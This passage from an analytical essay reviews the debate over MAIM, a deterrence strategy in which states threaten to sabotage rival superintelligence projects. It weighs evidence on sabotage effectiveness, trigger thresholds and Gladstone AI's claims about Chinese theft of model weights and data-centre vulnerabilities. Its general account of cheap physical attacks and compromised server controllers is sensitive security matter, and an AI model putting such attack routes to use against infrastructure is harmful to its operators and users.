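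MIRI has some evidence that sabotage delays a project rather than defeating it. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier copy of a model. In war games based on *AI 2027* and another scenario, sabotage by the two sides slowed AI work but never stopped it. The war games are the weakest evidence, because their results depend partly on the organisers' assumptions about sabotage.

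Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less dangerous methods. If it hardened its data centres and refused inspections, other countries would know its intentions and could take stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, that MAIM would slow a race rather than prevent one.

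Secrecy also makes it harder for sabotage to serve as a warning. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI attacks would be hard to trace, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to communicate "rising discomfort". A hidden bug that looks like an ordinary fault may do the most damage, but the victim won't recognize it as a warning. Once the attacker makes the warning clear, the victim can look for the bug and fix it.

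The critics' other main complaint is that nobody knows which step should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the moment when large numbers of AI systems do AI research with no human help. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no time to react and that developers will approach the line gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years after that point. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat works, because China may be saving its access for a war.

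Inspections could make the line easier to monitor, but MIRI considers the argument for them circular, because a country is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs them to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

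### Vulnerability or resilience

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each country watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and likely to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes this danger, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They are right that both countries would have a motive for sabotage anyway, but under MAIM, the two countries would also choose to leave their AI projects exposed.

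Mazarr would do the opposite. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each superpower's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, while MAIM depends on the ability to strike first. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to harden, hide and disperse its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the American AI industry more resilient.

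Mazarr would therefore want to fix this weakness in American security, while under MAIM fixing it completely would be provocative. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would make one country dominant. If an intelligence recursion happened instead, well-protected American data centres would do nothing to reassure China.

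### Gladstone AI's evidence

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris reject the restraint that MAIM depends on. They run Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers, and concluded that the United States has no real lead until it secures its AI companies.

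They describe theft and sabotage as parts of one Chinese plan. China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, secretly sabotage the company's remaining work, and have Chinese developers finish building the system. China would be using sabotage to win the race, rather than to stop it as in MAIM. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, thought this plan was the most likely outcome.

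The evidence of theft is weaker than the claims about it. Harris and Harris say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers, and that insiders told them states were regularly stealing model weights. The insiders are anonymous, and one was repeating a joke that he worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab". The public cases they cite include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, Linwei Ding's theft from Google, and a stolen Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. These cases show that China is interested and sometimes succeeds, but none involves the weights of a leading model.

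Harris and Harris have better evidence that American data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. In November 2024 they toured one with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion site. Its head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Perrigo reports that China might also hold back replacement parts. But the operators were describing a physical attack, which would need agents or equipment near the site. Harris and Harris also say a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness. They redacted the method, so outsiders can't check it.

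China could also use a data centre's components to sabotage it. Harris and Harris say that most electrical substations contain Chinese-made components, which they warn China could use for sabotage. They also worry about a small controller that monitors each server and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the chips for these controllers. Harris and Harris expect China to target ASPEED but give no evidence that China has already compromised the chips.

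Harris and Harris think a country in a race must protect itself against theft and sabotage together, because an attack that disabled its most secure data centre would force it to stop work or move the model to a less secure one, where it would be easier to steal. They accept that this doesn't apply if both countries are only trying to stop each other from building superintelligence, which is the situation MAIM is meant to create. But they doubt the two could agree to this, because none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously.

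The report covers American ability in much less detail. Harris and Harris want the United States to disrupt Chinese AI projects "from day one", but they redacted much of their discussion of how, and they describe no American operation against a Chinese AI developer. They also call for better intelligence on China's progress, partly because it might let the United States safely choose not to build superintelligence, an option it currently lacks. If they are right, the United States doesn't yet know enough about Chinese projects for MAIM to work.
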